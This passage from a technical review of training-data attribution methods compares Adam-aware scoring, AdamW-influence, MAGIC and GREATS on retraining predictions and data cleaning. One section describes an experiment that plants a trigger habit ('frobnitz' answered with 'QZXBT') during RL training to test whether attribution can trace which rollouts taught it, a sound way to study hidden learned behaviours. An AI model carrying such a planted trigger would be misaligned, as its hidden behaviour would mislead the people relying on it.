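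The measured overhead of scoring was small. On GPT-2, with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, ordinary AdamW training processed 92.4 samples per second on one A100, and training with scoring processed 87.9, about 5% fewer. Computing a separate Adam update for every sample reduced the rate to 25.6. Scoring left peak memory almost unchanged at about 5.2 GB, while the separate updates required 13.0 GB.

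The approximation is least accurate at the start of training, when Adam's second-moment estimate is based on only a few steps. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the exact Adam-aware scores in the main comparison, but 0.75 for 50 samples from the first ten steps.

### Five correlations

The paper contains several correlations that seem to measure how badly SGD formulas fail under Adam, but they compare different things:

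| Pearson correlation | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 0.058 | Shapley values from retraining with SGD and from retraining with Adam |
| 0.11 | SGD-based scores and "true contributions under Adam", with no experiment named |
| 0.74 | SGD-based scores and true changes in utility, mentioned only in the introduction |
| 0.843 | SGD-based scores and the loss changes from single Adam steps, in one run |
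| 0.999 | Adam-aware scores and the same single-step loss changes |

The source of the headline figure, 0.11, is unclear. It may come from a plot that the paper describes in two different ways. According to the caption, the plot compares SGD-based scores with the true utility in a model trained with Adam, but according to the main text, it compares scores from separate SGD and Adam runs. The second comparison wouldn't test the stand-in, because the stand-in applies the SGD formula to the path that Adam took.

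The correlation of 0.058 doesn't test it either. A correlation that low suggests that a sample's value depends on the optimizer, but noise from retraining can produce one by itself. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found correlations just as low between leave-one-out influences from different starting parameters with the same optimizer. Ding and colleagues don't compare two sets of Adam retrainings, so the effect of the optimizer can't be separated from the noise.

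The 0.843 is the most relevant figure for someone with SGD-based scores from an Adam run. It suggests that these scores capture much of a sample's immediate effect, though clearly less than Adam-aware scores do. When Ding and colleagues varied the learning rate from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$, the Adam-aware correlation stayed above 0.96, while the SGD-based one was lower and less stable.

However, both the 0.843 and the 0.999 measure agreement with the change in loss after one explicit Adam update. Neither involves retraining, so even the near-perfect agreement does not show how a sample affects the final model.

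### Pruning reviews and finding sources

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores are useful. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews with positive or negative labels. They then removed the lowest-scoring sentences, the highest-scoring ones or a random selection, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy on 872 validation sentences. The table gives averages over three seeds:

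| Optimizer and share removed | Lowest removed | Random removed | Highest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 85.6% |
| AdamW, 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| AdamW, 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| SGD, 10% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| SGD, 20% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 76.5% |
| SGD, 30% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 63.8% |

Removing the lowest-scoring sentences was always better than removing random ones, but the gains with AdamW were small. With 20% removed, the gap was about three sentences out of 872. The results also seem noisy, since removing the highest-scoring 20% of the data did less harm than removing the highest-scoring 10%. In a separate test with DistilGPT-2, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of the training text gave a lower validation loss than removing a random 20%.

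This experiment can't support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that scores don't transfer between optimizers, because they never used SGD-based scores to prune data for AdamW, which is what the stand-in does. They used Adam-aware scores to prune data for AdamW and SGD-based scores to prune data for SGD. Accuracy fell sharply under SGD even with random pruning, so the scores aren't the main cause. The SGD-based scores improved accuracy over random pruning by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 1.7 points for the Adam-aware scores.

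The second test does compare the two formulas directly. Ding and colleagues trained DistilGPT-2 on about 350,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and had another language model rewrite some of the training passages. Each rewritten passage served as a query, and they recorded where the original ranked among roughly 1,000 training passages:

| Query | Adam-aware score | SGD-based score | Influence function | BM25 |
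|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened or lightly edited | 3.4 | 166.4 | 140.8 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase | 6.6 | 150.0 | 151.8 | 1.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 96.6 | 192.6 | 152.6 | 169.8 |
| Same topic, different facts | 69.4 | 233.0 | 150.4 | 328.4 |

The Adam-aware score did far better than the SGD-based one throughout. BM25 did even better when the query shared many words with the original, but much worse when it didn't.

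The poor SGD results are suspicious, however. When Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on their own GPT-2 model, the SGD-based score ranked the original first out of about 320,000 passages for both excerpts and paraphrases. They also trained with AdamW, so optimizer mismatch alone doesn't explain an average rank of 166 out of 1,000 for a nearly identical text. Large differences in the models or the amounts of training data could have contributed.

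### Following a sample through the optimizer's state

Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence to estimate TSLOO, which requires following a sample's effect to the end of the run. The SGD version starts by shifting the parameters, which has the same effect as removing the sample from the batch. Under Adam the two differ, because removing the sample also changes both running averages. AdamW-influence therefore starts by changing the gradient. At step $s$, the batch's gradient becomes $G_s - \epsilon\, g_z$, where $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original run and $\epsilon = 1$ removes the sample.

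Per unit of $\epsilon$, this shifts the first moment by $\mu_s$ and the second moment by $\nu_s$:

$$\mu_s = -(1 - \beta_1)\, g_z, \qquad \nu_s = -2(1 - \beta_2)\, G_s \odot g_z$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The factor $2G_s$ appears because the second moment depends on the square of the gradient.

From then on, the method tracks three shifts together: $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ in the moments, and $\delta_k$ in the parameters. At each later step $k$, the shifted parameters change the batch's gradient by $H_k \delta_k$, which feeds into both moments:

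$$\mu_k = \beta_1 \mu_{k-1} + (1 - \beta_1)\, H_k \delta_k$$

$$\nu_k = \beta_2 \nu_{k-1} + 2(1 - \beta_2)\, G_k \odot H_k \delta_k$$

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1 - \eta_k \lambda)\, \delta_k - \eta_k \big( D_k \odot \hat\mu_k - S_k \odot \hat\nu_k \big)$$

The last line also applies at step $s$, where $\delta_s$ is zero. The hats stand for the same early-training corrections as before, and $D_k$ and $S_k$ are the derivatives of the Adam step:

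$$D_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_k} + c}, \qquad S_k = \frac{\hat m_k}{2\sqrt{\hat v_k}\, \big(\sqrt{\hat v_k} + c\big)^2}$$

The score is the dot product of the final shift $\delta_T$ with the query's gradient at the final model. Without the running averages, the division and weight decay, the recurrence reduces to the SGD version, $\delta_{k+1} = (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\delta_k$.

The term with $D_k$ accounts for what remains of the sample's gradient in Adam's momentum. The term with $S_k$ accounts for how the sample can change the distance that later samples move the parameters, an effect that doesn't exist in SGD. A very large gradient in some parameters raises their second moment, so Adam takes smaller steps in those parameters for a while. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, half of that increase remains after almost 700 steps.

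### The price of tracking three quantities

AdamW-influence uses the same backward calculation as data value embedding, including its approximate Hessians. It tracks three shifts instead of one, so its running matrix is three times as wide. Deng and colleagues therefore put this stage's memory and compute at three times those of the SGD version. Each sample's final embedding stays the same size, so scoring a new query takes no longer.

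Compression is harder with Adam, though. Data value embedding saves space with random projections, which mix many parameters into each stored number. This works for SGD because the calculation is linear, but Adam scales each parameter's update using that parameter's own second moment, which isn't possible once a projection has mixed the parameters together. Deng and colleagues instead choose a random subset of the parameters and ignore the rest. For the two language models they tested, the subset had to be very small, so they repeated the calculation with ten different subsets and averaged the scores.

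### Agreement with actual removal

Deng and colleagues compared both versions with TSLOO on four AdamW runs. In two runs, they trained a fully connected network (MLP) and a convolutional network (CNN) on MNIST. In the other two, they continued training GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on instructions. For each run, they removed randomly chosen samples one at a time, repeated the rest of training, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true effects. They used 200 samples for each MNIST network and 50 for each language model.

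| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| MLP | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| MLP | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| CNN | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| CNN | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| CNN | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
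| Llama 3.2-1B | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence was better in every case, with large gains on the language models. On GPT-2 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the correlation rose from 0.480 to 0.842. The largest relative gain was sixfold, for the CNN, but the correlation rose only from 0.015 to 0.090, so the scores were still almost useless. Matching the optimizer leaves other errors, which are larger at high learning rates.

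Deng and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training the two MNIST networks with SGD and applying both versions again. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD version had a correlation of 0.707 for the MLP and 0.808 for the CNN, while AdamW-influence had 0.047 and 0.036. This is good evidence that the gains come from matching the formula to the optimizer, since a generally better method would have done well on both kinds of run.

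All the runs in the table were very short. Judging by the batch sizes and amounts of data, the MNIST networks trained for 78 steps, GPT-2 for 48 and Llama for 64. These are reasonable lengths for a small fine-tuning job, but pretraining takes many thousands of steps. The tests therefore hardly cover the slow effects of the second moment, which can last for hundreds of steps.

### A cheap score or a longer memory

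The two methods differ most in how they treat a sample's effect on later steps. Adam-aware In-Run Data Shapley includes the momentum from earlier samples at each step but gives those samples no credit for it. A sample's score stops changing after its own step, even though most of its gradient's contribution to the parameter updates comes later, through momentum. AdamW-influence tracks that contribution, the sample's effect on the second moment, and how later training changes both.

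The omission may not matter much for ranking samples within one batch over the next few steps. The running average retains the same fraction of each sample's gradient, so the omitted effect is roughly proportional to the effect that the score counts, as long as the query's gradient and the second moment change slowly. The omission matters more over longer periods, when later data can cancel or amplify a sample's effect.

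The step-wise score adds only about 5% to the training time, but it needs the query in advance. AdamW-influence can score queries that arrive later, but it must save part of each sample's gradient and part of the optimizer's state during training, then run the larger backward calculation. Deng and colleagues also mention a method that needs fewer resources, LESS, which chooses fine-tuning data by adapting a single-step score to Adam. They didn't test Adam-aware In-Run Data Shapley against TSLOO, so its correlation of 0.999 with single-step loss changes can't be compared with the 0.842 that AdamW-influence reached on GPT-2.

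## When do the scores predict retraining, and when do they fail?

Matching the formula to the optimizer raised the correlation with true removal effects to 0.842 on a short GPT-2 run. For a small image network with a higher learning rate, the correlation was still only 0.090, so optimizer mismatch can't be the only problem. Deng and colleagues sort the possible errors by where they come from:

- Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training setup. Optimizer mismatch is the main one. The formula also needs the right batches, data order and learning rates, but a training log supplies those.
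- Algorithm errors come from approximations that make the scores affordable, above all the assumption that a sample's effect passes through each later step linearly.
- System errors are the small rounding differences between repeats of the same run. Retraining suffers from them too, so no attribution formula can remove them.

To compare their sizes, Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected MNIST network with AdamW, removed samples one at a time, and split up the error of the SGD-based score. The part that disappears on switching to AdamW-influence is the optimizer mismatch. Another part comes from a wrong estimate of the parameter shift. If removing a sample really changes the final parameters by $\Delta\theta$ and the method estimates $\delta_T$, this part is

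$$\big|\nabla \ell(\theta_T, q)^\top (\Delta\theta - \delta_T)\big|$$

The rest comes from the curvature of the query's loss and from the hardware.

Once the formula matched the optimizer, most of the remaining error at all three learning rates tested came from the estimated shift. This error arises in tracking the sample's effect through the steps between its use in training and the final dot product with the query's gradient. The dot product itself adds little error.

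### Learning rate and remaining steps

The error grows with the learning rate. For the fully connected network, the correlation between AdamW-influence and the true effects fell from 0.948 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ to 0.043 at $10^{-2}$. The 0.948 is less impressive than it looks, because the model hardly changes at that learning rate, which makes the effect of a sample easy to predict. Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 78 steps at $10^{-6}$ move it by less than 0.0001.

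The error also grows with the number of steps between a sample's use and the end of the run. In this test, AdamW-influence ranked the samples within each batch almost perfectly at every learning rate when the batch came just before the end, but it did worse on earlier batches.

GPT-2 shows how the two factors combine. Deng and colleagues trained it for three epochs on either 512 or 1,024 passages of 256 tokens, which works out at 48 or 96 steps:

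| Learning rate | Correlation, 48 steps | Correlation, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.672 | 0.327 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.787 | 0.471 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.810 | 0.785 |

Doubling the run's length halved the correlation at the highest learning rate but barely affected it at the lowest. The longer run also used twice as many passages, so length may not explain the whole difference.

### Estimating the error without retraining

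Measuring these errors takes one partial rerun per sample. Deng and colleagues derived a proxy that uses only the original run.

Let $e_t$ be the true parameter shift at step $t$ minus the estimated shift $\delta_t$. At each step, removing the sample changes the optimizer's update by a certain amount, and the linear formula predicts a slightly different amount. Call the difference $r_t$. The error then develops as

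$$e_{t+1} \approx (I - A_t)\, e_t - r_t$$

where $A_t$ describes how the update responds to a small change in the parameters. If $A_t$ is small, the differences simply add up, so $e_T \approx -\sum_t r_t$. For parameter $i$, the size of each difference is roughly

$$|r_{t,i}| \sim \eta_t \left( \frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}} + \frac{[H_t \delta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}} \right)$$

The first term arises because the gradient doesn't change linearly with the parameters, which is also true under SGD. The second term is specific to Adam and similar optimizers, and comes from their second moment.

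Both terms contain the square of the shift, which is why the learning rate matters so much. Raising the rate tenfold makes a sample's initial shift about ten times larger. If nothing else changes, each later step then adds about 1,000 times as much error, or 100 times as much relative to the shift.

Deng and colleagues tested the proxy on the two small MNIST networks at two learning rates, rerunning the training for all 4,992 samples each time. The Spearman correlation between the proxy and the true size of the error ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. They report that the proxy adds only one Hessian-vector product per step to the AdamW-influence computation.

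The proxy predicts the size of a score's error but not its direction, so it can't correct the score. It also grows with the shift, so discarding the samples with the largest predicted errors might remove the most influential ones.

Deng and colleagues blame the linear approximation for the error in the estimated shift. But AdamW-influence also replaces each Hessian with products of gradients, which affects the measured error too. MAGIC's predictions are also linear, but with exact derivatives they had an LDS of 0.91 after 2,000 steps on the image network of Chen and colleagues. The two tests differ because an LDS adds up scores over groups of samples, but linearity probably doesn't fully explain why AdamW-influence reached only 0.205 on a tiny network after 78 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$.

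### An entire pretraining run

If crude Hessians were the only reason the scores fail, exact derivatives should predict retraining for runs of any length. Lee and colleagues tested this in *MathaMAGICal* by applying MAGIC to models that learned arithmetic from scratch, using the GPT-2 design with 86 million or 152 million parameters. The models trained on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic that the researchers had generated themselves, so they knew which data could have taught the models arithmetic.

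The arithmetic training data came in four formats. Worked examples solved a problem step by step, in the same layout as the test. Primitive facts gave single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176. Verbal procedures described a calculation in English, and code traces wrote it as a short program. The training problems combined two operations in various orders but never added first and then multiplied. All 200 test problems used that order, and the query was the model's loss on their solutions. Models trained without arithmetic solved none, while the 152M model solved all 200 within the first third of its run.

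The full-run test used the 86M model, which trained for 30,518 steps. As MAGIC worked backward, the size of the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Growth of 0.4% per step over 30,518 steps multiplies a number by about $10^{53}$, and 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers much above $10^{38}$. Of the scores, 44.7% were infinite or undefined. These were presumably the scores of the earliest data, which the backward sweep reaches last.

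This exponential growth is a general problem with differentiating through a long process. According to *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026), the derivative of a process that learns over $t$ steps grows or shrinks like $e^{\lambda t}$, and a chaotic system has a predictability horizon of about $1/\lambda$ for the largest $\lambda$. Growth of 0.4 to 0.5% per step gives a horizon of 200 to 250 steps, less than a hundredth of the run.

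Lee and colleagues tried to stop the overflow by clipping the derivative whenever it became too large. This made every score finite, but the resulting LDS values of 0.217 and 0.168 couldn't be distinguished from zero. The clipped scores are also no longer the derivative of the run, because each clip shrinks the scores of all the earlier data relative to the later data.

They also tried a larger constant inside Adam's square root, which makes training smoother. With the constant at $10^{-4}$, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 189 under the standard recipe. No setting they tried both let the model learn arithmetic and kept the scores stable for the whole run.

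More precise arithmetic would prevent the overflow but might not make the predictions any better. The real effect of removing a document can't keep growing exponentially for 30,000 steps, as the derivative does. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that when training isn't smooth, no method that adds up scores for individual samples can predict the effect of removing them well.

### Short stretches of training

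MAGIC did far better over short stretches. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the 152M model, continued training from each for 100 steps on new text, and scored only the blocks of 512 tokens used in those steps. They then removed a random 1% of the blocks, repeated the 100 steps, and did this for 48 subsets per checkpoint:

| Stage at the start | Test problems solved | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
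| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

This accuracy disappears quickly in the 86M model. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. That fits a predictability horizon of 200 to 250 steps, although the match may be partly luck, since the growth rate came from a run with a different batch size. Batch size seems to matter too. A test with 64 blocks per step had an LDS of 0.08, but smaller batches also meant more steps for the same data, so Lee and colleagues don't say whether the batch size or the number of steps lowered the score.

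The number of steps can't be the only limit, because Chen and colleagues' image network trained for 2,000 steps. Their recipe included average pooling and other changes that make training smoother. How long the scores stay useful probably depends on how fast small changes grow under a given recipe. A developer can check that growth by tracking the size of the derivative during the backward sweep.

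The good results for the 152M model come from 100-step continuations whose training differed from the original run's. The continuations used 512 blocks per step instead of 64, kept the learning rate constant, and went through their data twice. The accurate scores therefore explain what the continuations learned, but are little help in explaining how the original model learned arithmetic over 91,553 steps. They also explain changes in loss rather than in the ability to solve arithmetic problems, since the number of solved problems hardly changed within any continuation.

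### The dot product at one checkpoint

Lee and colleagues compared MAGIC with a much simpler score, the dot product of each block's gradient with the query's gradient at the starting checkpoint. The dot product's LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.10 on four continuations of the 86M model and was 0.13 and 0.21 on two continuations of the 152M model. On the same retraining subsets, MAGIC's LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.99.

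This experiment tested neither TracIn nor In-Run Data Shapley. A step-wise score uses new gradients at every step, while the single-checkpoint score is computed from gradients taken before the first of the 100 steps. By the time the run reaches most of the blocks, the model and its gradients have changed. The single-checkpoint score also ignores Adam's rescaling. Its failure shows that one early checkpoint isn't enough, but doesn't show how well a sum over all 100 steps would do.

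Lee and colleagues planned to include SOURCE and TrackStar, an influence-function method that compresses gradients. But SOURCE exceeded their computing budget, and they set up TrackStar incorrectly and didn't rerun it. The fine-tuning test by Quirke and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect, with TrackStar reaching an LDS of 0.18, less than half of SOURCE's and far below MAGIC's.

A plausible list of top samples is weak evidence that a method works. The single-checkpoint scores looked convincing because they put arithmetic among the most helpful data and web text among the most harmful, as one would expect for an arithmetic test.

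### Effects that reverse during training

Even an accurate score can hide what a sample did if the sample's effect changed direction during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* shows this with a small linear network that learns the features of eight plants and animals. The network learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on the dog lowers the sparrow's loss at first, because both are animals, but raises it later, when the network has to learn how mammals and birds differ. Retraining without the dog showed the same reversal in the sparrow's loss over the course of the run.

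Another experiment removed the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt the network's performance on the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most.

Pythia language models showed similar reversals. Very early in training, examples of opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but the two began to interfere as the model learned to tell them apart. This evidence is less direct because it comes from Bayesian influence functions, which measure how the losses on two samples vary together when the parameters move randomly around a checkpoint, and retraining didn't confirm it.

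According to the paper, when a method adds up a sample's effects over the run, opposite effects may cancel. A total near zero can be right if only the final model matters, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which data the model learned a skill from. A score from a single checkpoint could have either sign, depending on the stage of training.

Rapid changes at these transitions might also explain why MAGIC's LDS dipped to 0.863 as the arithmetic skill appeared. But on the 86M model, LDS rose steadily from one stage to the next.

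### What carries over to another run

Lee and colleagues' rankings of single blocks hardly carried over to other runs, with correlations of at most 0.09. The top 5% of blocks from two runs overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

Each format's share of the extreme scores was much more stable. The table gives these shares for the 152M model as the skill appeared, where 1 means that a format's share of the extreme scores equals its share of the data:

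| Format | Most helpful 5% | Most harmful 5% | Problems solved after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 143.7 |

The last column comes from a separate test in which Lee and colleagues deleted one format at a time, trained for eight epochs from the same checkpoint, and averaged the results over three seeds. When they deleted the same number of random blocks instead, the model solved 148 problems on average.

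The order of the formats in the second column matches the order of the damage from deleting them. With four formats, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24. The harmful column also has the same order, so a format's share of harmful blocks predicts its value as well as its share of helpful ones does. The extreme scores seem to show which kinds of data the model is sensitive to, but not whether those kinds are good for it overall. Worked examples also share the test's layout, so part of their importance may come from teaching the layout instead of the arithmetic.

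### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. It produces several responses to a prompt, called rollouts, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used software called BehaviorTrace to test whether attribution could find the rollouts from which a model learned a planted habit.

The planted habit was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A 1.5-billion-parameter language model first saw ten examples of this, then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares each rollout with others for the same prompt. During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". The rollouts that received the bonus were the ones an attribution method should identify.

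In an earlier, very similar setup, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, depending on the seed. Removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference, so the bonus did strengthen the habit.

Nautiyal first gave all the rollouts in a step the same gradient and ranked them by TracInCP, by a version of TRAK, and by the cosine between gradients. On each of three seeds, about 40% of the top-ranked rollouts were right answers, compared with 9% for random guessing. A control that ranked steps only by gradient size, with no information about the habit, did about as well and beat the best of the other methods on two seeds.

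In GRPO, the rollouts for a prompt contribute nothing to the update if they all earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps where it applied had larger gradients. The methods had found the steps where the model was learning something. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps with a nonzero gradient, every method was close to chance. This was almost inevitable, because rollouts that share one gradient also share one score.

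Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout. A new problem appeared, because by this stage 82 to 93% of the responses contained the planted word, and those without it were unusual text for the model. Simply measuring how probable the model found each response separated the two groups at least as well as the gradients did. After correcting for this, Nautiyal measured how often each method ranked a rollout with the planted word above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing:

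| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Neither measure worked on all three seeds. When the model from seed 1 generated a new set of rollouts without being retrained, the figure for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is hard to tell from chance.

The gradients of the planted word alone were more promising. On all three seeds, their cosine similarity with the gradient of the habit was between 0.11 and 0.30. In a full response, the many irrelevant tokens obscure the few that matter. Scoring single tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts, although one made-up word is an unusually easy target.

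The per-rollout test is seriously limited because the rollouts it used never trained the model. The training logs didn't contain the text of the original rollouts, so Nautiyal used new ones from a saved checkpoint. The test therefore shows whether gradients can be used to recognise a rollout that displays the habit, not whether they can predict the effect of retraining without that rollout. The test also doesn't cover any of the propagated scores.

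### Is a score for one run worth having?

Rankings that change with the seed are of little use for planning the next run, so Panda et al. and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* both define influence over many possible runs.

Like Ilyas and Engstrom's work, *ExPLAIND* aims to explain one particular model. That aim is valid within that scope. If this model would have done worse without a certain document, that remains true even if a model trained with another seed would have done just as well without it.

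Single-run scores are useful only if they are accurate for the run that produced the model. Exact metagradients are accurate for short fine-tuning runs and some small image networks, but they were not accurate for Lee and colleagues' pretraining run. Scores from 100-step continuations were accurate, but they can't replace scores for the pretraining run itself. For now, the case for single-run scores is much stronger for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

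Averaging over seeds, which Ilyas and Engstrom suggest for questions about training in general, could take many runs. If the scores from any two runs have a correlation of $r$, the average over $R$ runs has a correlation with the long-run average of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{R\,r}{1 + (R - 1)\,r}}$$

The highest value of $r$ that Lee and colleagues found between seeds was 0.08. At that value, reaching a correlation of 0.9 requires averaging about 50 runs, each with its own backward sweep. If the true $r$ is zero, averaging will not help.

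Scoring whole categories of data is a more realistic goal, since patterns at that level did carry over. With only four formats, though, it is practical to delete each one and retrain, which gives a more direct answer. Category scores would save the most work for a developer with hundreds of data sources, too many to test by deletion.

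## Do the scores help to choose, clean or trace training data?

Scores that poorly predict the effect of removing one document can still be useful for cleaning a dataset. A filter, or a rule that picks half of each batch, only needs to be right on average over thousands of documents. Researchers can test either use by training on the chosen data and comparing the result with training on everything, or on a random selection of the same size.

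### Cleaning a pretraining dataset

In their paper on In-Run Data Shapley, Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on a random part of the Pile with about 10 billion tokens. They trained GPT-2 on it and scored every text, using the Pile's validation set as the query. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. They removed these and trained GPT-2 again, and the new run reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer iterations. First-order scores worked about as well. Filtering with influence functions also sped up training, but slightly less.

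The original run is a reasonable control. Removing a random 16% of the texts would leave the mix of data the same, so it should hardly change the loss after a given number of steps. But the comparison covers only attribution methods, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary text-quality filter would have done as well with much less computation.

The 25% saving also leaves out the time taken by the run that produced the scores. Going by the speeds that Wang and colleagues measured, a run with first-order scoring takes about 1.08 times as long as an ordinary one. If each later run is a quarter shorter, it takes five retrainings to recover the time spent on the scoring run, or nine with second-order scores. A developer who needed the first run anyway would recover the extra time much sooner. Scoring the data with a small model and training a large one on what remains could also reduce the share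 of time spent on scoring, but the experiment used GPT-2 for both.

A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a text is bad, because the score is relative to the Pile's validation set. Wang and colleagues found many low-quality texts among the 16%, but they acknowledge that others may just differ from the validation data. Removing texts with negative scores could therefore discard a rare kind of text that a developer wants the model to handle.

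The scores also depend on timing. In another study, Wang and colleagues used a mathematical text as the query and added up the second-order scores for each of the Pile's 16 domains over the first 10,000 steps. Papers from arXiv had by far the largest share, well above their share of the data. The total for general web pages was positive for the first few steps, then negative, then close to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text helps at first because it teaches grammar and common knowledge. They didn't check this by retraining, but if they are right, deleting a text for one negative score may remove something that would have helped at another stage.

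Evidence from fine-tuning is thinner, with only small gains over random pruning in Ding and colleagues' AdamW runs on film reviews.

### Choosing samples within each batch

Online selection scores samples during the run and uses the scores immediately, so it needs no separate scoring run. The best-known method based on in-run scores is GREATS (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). At each step, GREATS draws a large batch of candidates and computes each one's first-order score against a small validation set. It then picks the samples for the update one at a time.

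After each pick, GREATS lowers the scores of similar candidates. If it has just picked sample $p$, the score of every remaining candidate $z$ falls by

$$\eta_t^2\, g_z^\top H_q\, g_p$$

This is the same kind of curvature term as in second-order In-Run Data Shapley. In the earlier two-parameter example, the query's gradient was $(1, 2)$, the learning rate was 0.1 and the Hessian was the identity matrix. Suppose the candidates are sample A, with gradient $(2, 1)$, a copy of A, and sample C, with gradient $(0, 1.9)$. Their scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.38, so taking the top two would select A and its copy. GREATS picks A first, then lowers the copy's score by 0.05 to 0.35 and C's by 0.019 to 0.361, so it picks C next.

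*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) tests GREATS against regular training and random selection. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, with some of the responses in its fine-tuning data deliberately corrupted. The table gives average scores on four tasks:

| Method | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular training | 54.20 | 51.10 | 47.35 |
| Random selection | 52.55 | 49.60 | 45.70 |
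| GREATS | 54.58 | 52.70 | 50.10 |
| Loom | 56.53 | 55.40 | 53.30 |

GREATS beat random selection throughout, so the scores contain useful information. With 20% of the responses corrupted, only 9.8% of the samples it selected were corrupted. Its advantage over regular training was tiny on clean data and grew as the data got worse. It matched regular training's final average in 88% of the steps, but scoring slowed each step, so it still took 96% of the time. Loom, the paper's own method, did better and needed no separate validation set because it used the other samples in the batch as the reference.

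Results from pretraining are less favourable. In *OPUS* (2026), a model pretrained with GREATS averaged 39.2 over ten benchmarks, while four filters that choose text before training averaged 40.6 to 40.7. The paper's own method averaged 41.8. Like GREATS, it scores each candidate's effect over one step, but it also accounts for how the optimizer rescales gradients. Both comparisons come from papers that promote a rival method, so they may understate how well GREATS performs.

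### How far ahead to look

GREATS asks how much a sample would lower the validation loss immediately. Deng and colleagues generalise this by asking how much it would lower the loss $K$ steps later. At step $t$, they score each candidate as

$$s_t^{(K)}(z) = \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q)^\top \delta_{t+K+1}$$

where $\delta_{t+K+1}$ is the shift in the parameters, $K$ steps later, from leaving $z$ out of step $t$. They estimate it with AdamW-influence and keep the candidates with the highest scores.

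With $K = 0$, this is the scoring rule of GREATS, apart from the adjustment for similar samples and the choice of optimizer. Setting $K$ to cover the rest of the run would take too much computation during training, so the practical version is offline selection. A developer completes one run, scores all the samples over the whole run, and then trains a new model on the best ones.

A longer horizon captures more of how later steps change a sample's effect, but it also accumulates more error from the linear approximation. These errors grow with the learning rate, so the best horizon $K$ should be shorter when the learning rate is high. Deng and colleagues tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps with their fully connected network on MNIST. The best was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$, as predicted. The longest horizon they tried was the best at the lowest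 rate, so a longer one might have done better. They didn't test $K = 0$, so the results don't show how much looking ahead improves on a one-step score.

Deng and colleagues also compared online and offline selection on two MNIST networks and two fine-tuning tasks for Llama 3.2-1B. Online selection with a short horizon matched or beat offline selection in all four. The most detailed results are for Llama trained on 1% of Tulu 3, a collection of instructions with answers. The program kept either half or 80% of the data, and the queries were 16 examples from TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset. The table gives perplexity on the TyDi QA test set, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better:

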